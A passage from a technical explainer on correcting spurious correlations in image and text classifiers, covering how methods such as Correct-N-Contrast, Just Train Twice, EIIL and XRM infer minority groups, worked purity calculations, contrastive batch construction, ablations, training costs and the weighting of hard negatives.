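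The resulting clusters include most minority examples but also many others. On Waterbirds, the best-matching cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land in every run, but the guaranteed precision (the share of the cluster that belonged to the group) was only 19%. For blond men in CelebA, the figures were 88% and 14%. Clustering the representations of BiT, a large pretrained image model, raised precision for blond men to 93% and recovered 68% of the group. On the other datasets, BiT gave worse final results than the ERM representations, so a stronger encoder doesn't always separate the relevant groups.

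### How pure are the inferred groups?

Zhang and colleagues report that CNC's first model identifies the background in Waterbirds with 94.7% accuracy. That sounds high, but the minority groups are so small that a few errors on the majority can outnumber them. Suppose the figure applies to the training set and the error rate is 5.3% in every group. The landbirds labelled "water" would then be

$$0.947 \times 184 + 0.053 \times 3{,}498 \approx 174 + 185 \approx 360.$$

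Only 174 of these 360 (48%) are really on water. Of the 109 waterbirds labelled "land", 53 (49%) are really on land.

In CelebA, the first model identifies gender with 84.0% accuracy. With even errors, the blond people labelled "male" would be

$$0.84 \times 1{,}387 + 0.16 \times 22{,}880 \approx 1{,}165 + 3{,}661 = 4{,}826,$$

so about 24% would be men.

Garg and colleagues derive the general formula. If the majority makes up a share $\rho$ of the data and the first model gets the attribute wrong at rate $\epsilon$ in every group, the true minority share among the inferred minority examples is

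$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

Purity drops below half when $\epsilon$ exceeds the minority share $1-\rho$. For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues assume $\epsilon = 0.02$ and get a purity of 72%. With the 5.3% error rate of CNC's first model, the same formula gives 48.5%.

All these calculations assume that errors are spread evenly, which overall accuracy can't confirm. A network that had memorised every class label in Waterbirds would match the background on 95.0% of the training images, slightly more than the 94.7% for CNC's first model, but would find none of the 240 minority images. An accuracy of 94.7% implies about 254 errors. At best, none of these fall on minority images, and the inferred minority consists of 240 true examples and 254 false ones. Combined purity over both classes therefore can't exceed 49%, but the share of minority images found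 could be anything from none to all.

The CelebA figure is more informative. If the clusters only reproduced memorised hair-colour labels, they would match gender on just 55% of images, so a match of 84.0% means that they largely follow gender.

### The error set of Just Train Twice

JTT skips the attribute and uses the errors directly. It trains a first model $\hat{f}_{\text{id}}$ for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it gets wrong:

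$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat{f}_{\text{id}}(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

It then trains a second model from the start on the loss

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

In practice, each example in $E$ appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times per epoch and every other example once. If $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, this is ordinary ERM.

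*Just Train Twice* also reports how over-represented each group is in the Waterbirds error set. Combining those figures with the group sizes gives the approximate counts below. The last column uses $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 50$ as an example.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of group in the error set | Share of second-stage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 21% |
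| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 37% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 88% | 14% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 44% |

After upweighting, the background-only rule is right on about 65% of the second-stage data, down from 95%, so the shortcut is much less useful.

The errors are far from even. Landbirds on land are almost never in the error set, while 13% of waterbirds on water are. As a result, 95% of the misclassified landbirds are true minority examples, but only 26% of the misclassified waterbirds are. In CelebA, blond men make up roughly 11% of the misclassified blond people, less than half the share that the even-error calculation gave for CNC. JTT's first model differs from CNC's, so these figures don't measure CNC's purity, but they show that the assumption of even errors can be far from accurate.

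Most of the false positives in the error set come from the rarer class, waterbirds, because an undertrained network tends to favour the common class, landbirds. Upweighting these majority-group examples helps because it also balances the classes. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore depends on the mix of groups in the error set, and hardly at all on which images are included from each group.

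The error set also has to stay fixed. Recomputing it every 10 epochs from the second model's own errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when recomputing it every 50 epochs.

### A biased partner model

Learning from Failure trains both models at the same time and replaces the fixed error set with a continuous weight. Its biased model uses the generalised cross-entropy loss,

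$$\text{GCE}(p_y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example the model already gets right with 90% probability and 0.20 for one at 10%. Training therefore concentrates on the easy examples and reinforces the shortcut.

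The second model uses ordinary cross-entropy (CE), weighted for each example by

$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where $f_B$ is the biased model and $f_D$ the second one. Take a waterbird on land to which the biased model gives a 5% chance of being a waterbird and the second model 50%. Its weight is 0.81. A waterbird on water with probabilities of 99% and 80% has a weight of 0.04.

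Accuracy on balanced test data rose from 35.3% to 63.4% on the hardest version of Colored MNIST that Nam and colleagues tried, where colour matched digit in 99.5% of training images. The training uses no group labels, but the results depend on how the settings are chosen. In the comparison in *Just Train Twice*, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.0% when the settings were chosen using validation group labels and 44.1% when they were chosen using average accuracy.

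### Searching for the most revealing split

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) builds on invariant learning, which looks for features whose relation to the class is the same in every environment (a subset of the data collected under particular conditions). Its method, EIIL, searches for the division of the data into environments across which this relation varies most for the first model's features.

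It keeps the first model $\Phi$ fixed and gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. The loss in that environment is

$$\tilde{R}^e(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x_i), y_i),$$

where $w$ is a number that multiplies the model's outputs. EIIL adjusts the probabilities to make the gradient of this loss with respect to $w$, taken at $w = 1$, as large as possible. A large gradient means that rescaling the model's outputs would noticeably reduce the loss in that environment.

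Suppose the first model uses only the background. Making its outputs more extreme would lower the loss on images where background and class agree, while shrinking or reversing them would lower it where they disagree. Creager and colleagues prove that, for such a model, splitting the images by whether background and class agree violates invariance the most. On Waterbirds, most images from both minority groups ended up in the same environment, and training on the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%. On CivilComments-WILDS, Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation that separated the first model's errors from its correct predictions, so EIIL and JTT divide that dataset in the same way.

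### Removing the need for validation labels

XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, addresses memorisation by judging each example with a network that hasn't trained on it. It splits the training set randomly in half and trains one network on each half. During training, each network also makes predictions for the other's half. If the prediction for an example differs from its label, XRM may replace the label with the prediction. With $n$ classes and a predicted probability $p$, the chance of this is

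$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

For two classes this equals $2p - 1$, so a mistake made with 90% confidence changes the label 80% of the time, and a 50:50 guess never changes it. The networks therefore train increasingly on each other's mistakes, which pushes both towards the shortcut. XRM selects settings by the number of changed labels at the end of training, which requires no group labels. It then marks an example as a likely minority case if either network's prediction differs from the original label.

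Group DRO performed as well with XRM's groups as with human labels on Waterbirds and CelebA. XRM's groups were less reliable with a method that discards data until all groups are the same size. With that method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.7% using XRM's groups and 87.1% using human labels. On CivilComments, it was 44.6% using XRM's groups and 71.1% using human labels.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) proposes GIC, which trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute. GIC uses a comparison dataset in which the attribute and the class are linked differently. A feature that predicts the class in one dataset but not in the other is probably spurious. In a test with two artificial features, GIC's decision boundary was much closer than ERM's to that of a purely spurious classifier. GIC doesn't require group labels,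 but the comparison data must have a different mix of groups.

*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks the examples in each class instead of dividing them into groups. It trains a network with extra weight on easy examples. Once the network predicts an example's class with enough confidence, Sebra records the example's rank and removes it from training. Suppose most cows in a dataset stand on grass in daylight and most camels in desert at night. The network first learns the background. After the examples that fit this pattern are removed, it learns the lighting, and only then the animals. The ranking determines the pairs for contrastive training. Negatives have the same rank as the anchor, and positives, which come later in the ranking, have fewer spurious cues.

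Another option is to label the attribute for a small part of the training set. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes PG-DRO, which trains a group predictor on these labelled examples and uses its probabilities directly, so an image with a 70% chance of having a water background counts 70% towards one group and 30% towards the other. Shen and colleagues' own version trains the predictor to improve the final classifier's validation loss across groups, so its group predictions don't need to be accurate. SpurCon, a contrastive method for frozen pretrained models, also relies on a few attribute labels.

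| Method | What it infers | Group labels or other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| CNC | An attribute value for each example | Validation group labels |
| GEORGE | Clusters within each class | None |
| JTT | A set of likely minority examples | Validation group labels |
| Learning from Failure | A weight for each example | None to train; validation group labels for good settings |
| EIIL | Two environments | None to infer; validation group labels often guide the settings |
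| XRM | Two environments | None |
| GIC | An attribute value for each example | None, but comparison data with a different correlation |
| Sebra | A ranking within each class | None for the ranking |
| PG-DRO | Group probabilities | Attribute labels for a small part of the training set |

### How much do wrong groups matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST. They gave CNC and JTT the true colours in place of first-stage predictions, then replaced each one at random with probability $p$. The purity in the last row below is calculated assuming replacements are drawn evenly from the five colours.

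| Noise probability $p$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNC, worst-group accuracy | 80.6% | 76.5% | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| JTT, worst-group accuracy | 78.4% | 70.2% | 53.8% | 43.6% |
| Purity of the inferred minority | 100% | 39% | 6% | 2% |

At $p = 0.01$, about 380 majority images already look like minority ones, more than the roughly 240 true exceptions among the 48,000 training images. This lowers JTT's score by eight points and CNC's by four. CNC stays ahead at every noise level, but the standard deviations at the two highest levels are 6 to 7 points, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

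CNC may tolerate mistakes in the inferred groups better than JTT because a wrongly inferred colour doesn't change the class labels. Pulling together two digits of the same class and colour is less useful than pulling together two of different colours, but it does no harm. JTT gives a digit wrongly identified as an exception the same large weight as a true exception.

On the photographic datasets, CNC did almost as well with inferred groups as with true attribute labels, which raised its worst-group accuracy by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 points on CelebA. Inferred groups with low purity can therefore still give good results, at least when the class labels are correct.

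### Mislabelled examples

Wrong class labels are more damaging because a mislabelled majority example looks just like a minority one. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a network that uses the background predicts "landbird" and appears to be wrong. With 1% of labels flipped at random, Waterbirds would contain about 35 such images alongside 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. With 10% flipped, there would be about 350 alongside 50, so seven in eight apparent waterbirds on land would be landbirds. Upweighting these images would teach the second model the wrong class.

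*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this symmetric noise, which affects all groups at the same rate, from noise concentrated in minority groups. Concentrated noise has the opposite effect on group inference. If 30% of the waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", about 17 of the 56 fit the background rule. The first model appears to classify these 17 correctly, so they are grouped with the majority, and only 39 correctly labelled examples remain in the minority group. Jo and colleagues found that an earlier remedy, which corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, performs much worse under this kind of noise.

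Their own method, POTER, doesn't use the first model's errors. It builds a reference distribution from validation examples with correct class and group labels, giving minority groups more weight. It then computes the cheapest way to transform the training data into the reference data, moving examples only within their labelled class. This calculation assigns each training example a number $f_i$, which is high if giving the example more weight would make the transformation costlier. The training weight is

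$$w_i \propto w_i^0\, e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $w_i^0$ is a starting weight and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. A landbird labelled as a waterbird is far from the real waterbirds in the reference data, so it should get a low weight. Jo and colleagues report that POTER substantially outperforms earlier methods under both kinds of noise. It depends on a clean validation set with group labels, so it replaces one source of error with a stricter data requirement.

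### Several attributes, many values and late cues

Dividing examples into majority and minority also fails when a dataset has several spurious attributes. In the cows and camels example, a first model that follows the background correctly classifies a cow on grass at night. JTT would count it as a majority example, even though cows in the dataset usually appear in daylight. The second model could then stop using the background and rely on lighting instead. Kappiyath and colleagues designed Sebra for this case and report that it outperforms earlier methods that don't use group labels on several datasets, including UrbanCars, CelebA and ImageNet-1K. Its ranking assumes that examples with fewer spurious cues are always harder to learn, so an unusual pose or a blurred photograph could distort it.

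A related limit applies when the attribute has more values than there are classes. A two-class model has only two possible predictions, and CNC makes only as many clusters as there are classes, so neither can distinguish the eight identities in CivilComments-WILDS, let alone comments that mention several. GEORGE is more flexible because it chooses the number of clusters from the data. Given skin-lesion photographs without labels for patches or biopsies, it separated benign lesions with a coloured patch from those without one. In 70% of runs, it also isolated a group made up mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy.

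All the methods that rely on a biased first model fail if that model hasn't learned the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues showed this on a two-class Colored MNIST in which colour matched the label about 85% of the time. They varied the share of randomly flipped labels, which determines how well shape predicts the label. With 25% flipped, colour was the better predictor, ERM learned colour, and EIIL raised test accuracy from 13.8% to 68.4%. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor and ERM did well on its own. EIIL did poorly there because it inferred its environments from a model that already used shape. When they supplied a first model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

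## Training the second model with contrastive batches

After the first model has predicted a class for every training example, CNC trains a second network on comparisons in which the background is misleading. Each anchor gets positives that share its class but not its first-stage prediction, and negatives that share its prediction but not its class. Because the first model predicts largely from the background, a positive usually shows the same kind of bird on the other background, and a negative usually shows the other kind of bird on the same background. In the example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, the anchor is a waterbird on water, the positive is a waterbird on land that the first model classified as a landbird, and the negative is a landbird on water that it classified as a waterbird.

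### The procedure

1. Train the regularised first model and store its prediction $\hat{y}_i$, either a class or a cluster label, for every training example.
2. Set up a new network with the same architecture. For Waterbirds, this is a ResNet-50 with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.
3. Take an anchor with class $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$. Draw $M$ positives at random from the examples with class $y$ and a prediction other than $\hat{y}$. Draw $N$ negatives from the examples with a class other than $y$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$.
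4. Compute a contrastive loss on the representations and a cross-entropy loss on the class scores, and use a weighted sum of the two to update the network.
5. Repeat with other anchors for several epochs, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

CNC picks an anchor first and builds the batch around it. Most contrastive methods instead divide the data into random batches and look for positives and negatives within each batch. That would work badly here because a random batch of 68 Waterbirds images contains an average of 0.8 waterbirds on land, and nearly half of such batches contain none.

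### A batch from Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues use 17 positives and 17 negatives for each anchor. They also swap roles to get a second set of comparisons from each batch. The first positive becomes an anchor, and its positives are the original anchor and 16 more images of the same kind. The new anchor needs its own negatives, so the batch grows to $2M + 2N = 68$ images. The table shows the result for a waterbird on water, assuming that the first model's predictions match the background exactly.

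| Role in the batch | Class | First-stage prediction | Group | Images available | Images drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, and positives after the swap | Waterbird | Waterbird | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 17 |
| Positives, one of which is the anchor after the swap | Waterbird | Landbird | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 17 |
| Negatives for the original anchor | Landbird | Waterbird | Landbirds on water | 184 | 17 |
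| Negatives after the swap | Landbird | Landbird | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 17 |

A batch built around a landbird on land also contains 17 images from each group, with the roles swapped. Classifying by background alone is therefore correct for exactly half of the images in every batch, compared with 95% of the training set.

The batches draw on very few distinct positives. Each batch uses 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land, or 30% of the group. The pseudo-code starts one batch from every image that the first model classifies correctly. With 4,555 such images, the network would process each waterbird on land about 1,400 times per epoch, and nearly 7,000 times over the five epochs of training. ERM processes each image 300 times in 300 epochs. CNC changes how often the network trains on the rare images and what it compares them with, but it can't add to their variety. The first model also places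 some waterbirds on the wrong background, so the actual pool of positives is less pure than the table indicates.

If the training set has no minority examples, the rule can't find any correct positives. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested other methods in that situation. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the minority groups were missing from training. The paper's own method creates the missing combinations by learning to separate foreground from background, using 287 extra images with coarse patch labels.

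For building CNC's 68-image batch, the paper's prose is a better guide than its pseudo-code. The pseudo-code line that draws positives repeats the condition for negatives, apparently by mistake. Code that followed it literally would use landbirds on water as the positives, and training would pull waterbirds and landbirds together. The paper's formula for the batch loss has a smaller misprint, a plus sign on the negatives in the denominator.

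### The contrastive loss

CNC applies the supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues to representations rescaled to length 1. The set $P(i)$ now contains only the $M$ chosen positives, and $A(i)$ contains those positives and the $N$ chosen negatives. If $M = N$, all positives have similarity $s^+$ to the anchor and all negatives have similarity $s^-$, the anchor's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ simplifies to

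$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log M + \log\!\left(1 + e^{(s^- - s^+)/\tau}\right).$$

Three idealised encoders illustrate the effect of the sampling rule. The first represents the bird type as +1 or −1, the second represents the background in the same way, and the third represents both. Each encoder then rescales its output to length 1. With 17 positives, 17 negatives and $\tau = 0.1$, the losses are as follows.

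| What the encoder represents | Similarity to positives | Similarity to negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background | −1 | 1 | 22.8 |
| Bird and background equally | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Only the bird | 1 | −1 | 2.8 |

The loss per anchor can't fall below $\log 17 \approx 2.83$, because 17 positives have to share the total similarity. So a training curve that levels off near this value is a sign of success.

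In this idealised case, the loss can be close to its minimum while the encoder still represents the background. If the background accounts for 30% of the squared length of the representation, the similarities are 0.4 for positives and −0.4 for negatives, and the loss is only 0.0003 above its minimum. The loss depends on how much closer the positives are than the negatives, and has almost no gradient once that difference is several times $\tau$. It therefore doesn't guarantee the very low background information that Zhang and colleagues measured on Waterbirds.

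### The joint objective

The second model also has to learn to classify, so CNC minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ is the average cross-entropy over the images in the batch and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With role swapping, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the sum of the losses for the two anchors. The contrastive part updates only the encoder. The cross-entropy part updates both the encoder and the linear classifier, and it uses the representations before rescaling, so the classifier can also use their length.

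At test time the second model works like any ordinary classifier. It needs no positives, no negatives and no first-stage prediction.

### Three design choices

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of CNC at a time and retrained it on Waterbirds. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Version | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default CNC | 88.5% (0.3) | 90.9% (0.1) |
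| With a projection head | 82.4% (1.8) | 88.7% (0.6) |
| Without role swapping (one-sided) | 85.2% (3.6) | 90.1% (1.6) |
| Encoder first, then classifier | 84.0% (1.7) | 87.7% (1.1) |

The projection head, the small extra network that Khosla and colleagues use, reduces the representation from 2,048 numbers to 128 in this ablation. Contrastive training removes differences between an anchor and its positives, and some of these, such as colour or orientation, may be useful later. A head is usually added so that it can discard them while the encoder keeps them. In CNC, however, the main difference between anchor and positive is the spurious attribute, which the encoder is supposed to lose. Even a simple linear head from 2,048 dimensions to 128 ignores at least 1,920 of them, so the encoder could store the background there without increasing the contrastive loss. CNC therefore applies the loss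 directly to the encoder's output.

Role swapping doubles the number of comparisons per batch and lets images that the first model misclassified act as anchors. The evidence for it is weaker than for the other two choices. The one-sided version scored 3.3 points lower, but its scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points over only three runs.

Swapping also changes the classifier's training data. Without the extra images, a batch built around a waterbird on water would contain that image, 17 waterbirds on land and 17 landbirds on water. The background would be misleading in 34 of the 35 images, so cross-entropy on this batch would teach the network to associate land with waterbirds and water with landbirds. A one-sided implementation should therefore still compute cross-entropy on a balanced batch.

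In the last row of the table, the encoder trains with the contrastive loss alone, and then a linear classifier trains on the frozen encoder with cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that joint training does better because cross-entropy helps separate the classes and keeps the average error low while the encoder is still learning.

All the variants used the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose for the default. A projection head, for instance, might work better with a different temperature or more epochs, so the default's advantage may be smaller than the table suggests.

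### Why later fine-tuning undoes the gain

Freezing the encoder in that experiment was necessary. When Zhang and colleagues kept training the whole network with cross-entropy on the biased data, the gap between worst-group and average accuracy grew back to roughly that of ERM.

The composition of the data offers a likely explanation. For an image with representation $z$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

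$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = W^\top(p - e_y),$$

where $p$ contains the predicted class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent therefore moves each image towards its own class, and moves it further if the prediction is uncertain or wrong. A new classifier is unsure about every image, so at first all images push with similar strength.

Suppose the encoder shifts every image with a water background slightly towards the waterbird side, and every image with a land background slightly towards the landbird side. On the original training set, this lowers the loss on 4,555 images and raises it on 240, so the encoder learns the background again, with no contrastive loss to pull the groups back together. In one of CNC's balanced batches, the same shift lowers the loss on half the images and raises it on the other half, so the two effects roughly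 cancel.

Training in sequence can work if the later data don't contain the correlation. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) generates versions of each image with random backgrounds and uses them as positives in a contrastive stage. It then trains the network on the generated images with Group DRO and reaches a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds. Training on the same images with Group DRO but without the contrastive stage reached 89.6%, so the contrastive stage added only 2.9 points.

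### How much comes from the balanced batches

CNC adds a contrastive loss to ERM and also computes cross-entropy on batches in which the spurious attribute hardly predicts the class. The second change resembles the upweighting in *Just Train Twice* and could improve robustness on its own.

Setting $\lambda = 0$ would isolate the effect of the batches. Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on Colored MNIST, but their lowest value was 0.2.

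| $\lambda$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 70.4% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Average accuracy | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 88.4% |

Correct-N-Contrast concludes that CNC works well for any $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.9. Results in that range are similar, with most differences no larger than the variation between runs. But the choice of $\lambda$ affects how CNC compares with other methods. CNC beats GEORGE (76.4%) only at $\lambda = 0.8$, and at $\lambda = 0.4$ it scores slightly below JTT (74.5%).

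Even at $\lambda = 0.2$, where cross-entropy has four times the weight of the contrastive loss, worst-group accuracy is 70.4%, compared with 0.0% for ERM. The JTT result is the closest available substitute for a result at $\lambda = 0$. For this dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran JTT with each misclassified digit repeated about 1,100 times, so that misclassified digits were as common as correctly classified ones. Balancing the data this way thus accounts for most of the improvement over ERM on Colored MNIST, and the contrastive loss may add about three points.

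An experiment with Predictive Group Invariance (PGI) on Waterbirds supports the same conclusion. PGI trains a network to give similar class probabilities to examples of the same class from different inferred groups. Zhang and colleagues replaced its ordinary random batches with batches built the same way as CNC's, and this change alone raised its worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 79.5%. CNC's accuracy is still nine points higher, but the loss may not explain all of that difference, because PGI also infers its groups differently.

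### Settings and cost

The settings below are those of the Zhang and colleagues experiments. LeNet-5 is a small image network, and BERT is a pretrained language network.

| Setting | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments-WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | BERT |
| Positives and negatives per anchor | 32 each | 17 each | 64 each | 16 each |
| Examples per batch | 128 | 68 | 256 | 64 |
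| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Contrastive weight $\lambda$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Batches per weight update | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Second-stage epochs | 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| First-stage time | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Second-stage time | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 32.2 hours | 37.6 hours |

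CNC trains the image networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, and BERT using AdamW with gradient clipping. By default, $M$ and $N$ are as large as the sampling rule and the GPU's memory allow. CNC adds up the gradients from 32 or 128 batches before each update, so each update on Waterbirds uses 2,176 images. This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't give an anchor more negatives, because each anchor is compared only with examples in its own batch.

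CNC's official code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source repositories. Its dependencies include PyTorch and umap-learn, which implements UMAP, the method CNC uses to compress representations before clustering.

The times are for one NVIDIA P100 GPU, or one V100 for CivilComments-WILDS. On Waterbirds, the second stage takes slightly longer than the first. On CelebA, it takes almost 11 times as long, and the two stages together take about 35 hours. The low number of CNC epochs understates the training time, because each anchor has its own batch, which makes an epoch much longer than an ordinary one.

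The number of batches per epoch isn't entirely clear. The pseudo-code starts one batch from each correctly classified image, but according to the discussion of running time, the number of misclassified images limits the length of training. On Waterbirds, the reported time of 1.8 hours fits the pseudo-code. At the first stage's rate of about 266 images per second, that is enough time for 1.7 million images, and five epochs of one batch per correctly classified image need 1.55 million. On CelebA, the same calculation leaves time for only about 23,000 batches per epoch, far fewer than the number of correctly classified images. Either training stopped early or the code used fewer batches, so anyone reproducing the CelebA result should tune the number of batches.

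Tuning adds to the compute required. Zhang and colleagues considered two temperatures, two values of $\lambda$, two weight decays and two learning rates for CelebA. Trying every combination would take 16 runs, or about 515 GPU hours for the second stage alone. Published comparisons often omit tuning. For example, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) compares methods only by the compute needed for the first model and the number of examples used in robust training.

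Later contrastive methods can be much faster to train. *SpurCon* (2026), which trains on top of a frozen pretrained model, reports a total training time about 5.5 times shorter than JTT's, but doesn't compare its training time with CNC's.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training is an older way to remove unwanted information from a representation. Researchers developed it for domain adaptation, where a classifier has to work on data from a new source, or domain. A second classifier learns to predict each example's domain from its representation, while the encoder learns representations that prevent this but still support the main classification task.

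Zhang and colleagues tested a standard version, DANN, with the same ResNet-50 and class labels for all training images. They used the first model's predictions to define the domains in two ways. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 37.4% when the domains were the inferred backgrounds and 67.3% when they were the inferred majority and minority examples. ERM reached 62.6% and CNC reached 88.5%.

Their explanation is that DANN aligns whole domains without regard to class. This is harmful when the domains are backgrounds, because the proportion of each class differs between them. In the training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. If the representations had the same distribution for both backgrounds, any classifier using them would label the same share of each as waterbirds, so its error rates on the two backgrounds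 would add up to at least 83 percentage points. The encoder therefore can't remove all information about the background without losing accuracy on the training set. CNC avoids this conflict because it aligns images only with others of the same class.

The conflict almost disappears when the domains are the majority and minority examples, because waterbirds make up 23% of each. This may be why that version did better. It still fell 21 points short of CNC, and the class shares don't explain that gap, since a representation of the bird alone would in principle satisfy both of its objectives. One possible reason is that the minority domain contains only 240 of the 4,795 images, which gives the domain classifier little to learn from.

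On CelebA, dividing the images into majority and minority examples doesn't balance the classes. If the first model predicts hair color from gender alone, 25% of the people it classifies correctly are blond, compared with 2% of those it misclassifies. DANN's worst-group accuracy with these two groups as domains was 47.2%, about the same as ERM's 47.7%.

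## Choosing negatives and positives, and what goes wrong with hard negatives

CNC samples only negatives that seem to share the anchor's background. The contrastive loss then gives most of the weight to the negatives closest to the anchor. This weighting helps training work against a shortcut, but a few bad examples can dominate the loss.

### How the loss weights each negative

Let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between the anchor and example $k$, and let $q_k$ be that example's softmax share, the fraction of $\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$ that it contributes. For an anchor with $M$ positives, the supervised contrastive loss can be written as

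$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p} \frac{s_p}{\tau} + \log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}.$$

A negative appears only in the second term, while a positive appears in both. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_n} = \frac{q_n}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_p} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(q_p - \frac{1}{M}\right).$$

So gradient descent pushes each negative away in proportion to its softmax share. It pulls a positive closer if the positive's share is below $1/M$ and pushes it away if the share is above $1/M$. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) and *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) derive the same weight for negatives when there is one positive.

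Suppose an anchor has one positive at similarity 0.2, a hard negative at 0.8 and an easy negative at 0.0.

| Example | Similarity | Share at $\tau = 0.1$ | Share at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.2 | 0.25% | 20.0% |
| Hard negative | 0.8 | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Easy negative | 0.0 | 0.03% | 13.4% |

The hard negative gets $e^{0.8/\tau}$ times the weight of the easy one, a factor of about 5 at $\tau = 0.5$, 3,000 at 0.1 and 9 million at 0.05. Zhang and colleagues tested CNC only at $\tau = 0.05$ and 0.1, so their experiments don't show how it would perform with a milder weighting.

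The effect is just as strong in a larger batch. With one negative at a similarity of 0.8 and 16 at 0.0, the hard negative gets 99.5% of the weight on negatives at $\tau = 0.1$, but only 24% at $\tau = 0.5$.

Rescaling the representations to length 1 weakens this effect slightly, because it multiplies the force on an example by $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, which is 0.6 at a similarity of 0.8 and 0.14 at 0.99. A negative almost identical to the anchor therefore has a large share but moves less than it would without the rescaling.

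### Why plain pairs can be separated by the background

Plain supervised contrastive training chooses pairs by class alone, so in Waterbirds about 94% of positives share the anchor's background and about 94% of negatives don't.

Consider an encoder that represents only the background, giving a similarity of 1 to images with the same background and $1-d$ to the rest. With $u = d/\tau$, its loss is

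$$\mathcal{L}(u) = \log 17 + \log(1 + e^{-u}) + \frac{u}{17}.$$

An encoder that represents nothing has $u = 0$ and a loss of 3.53. The best background-only encoder has $e^u = 16$ and a loss of 3.06, and a perfect bird encoder has a loss of 2.83. The background alone therefore gives about two-thirds of the possible reduction. At $\tau = 0.1$, the background-only encoder needs a similarity difference of only 0.28 to reach its best loss, so even a faint trace of the background can lower the loss.

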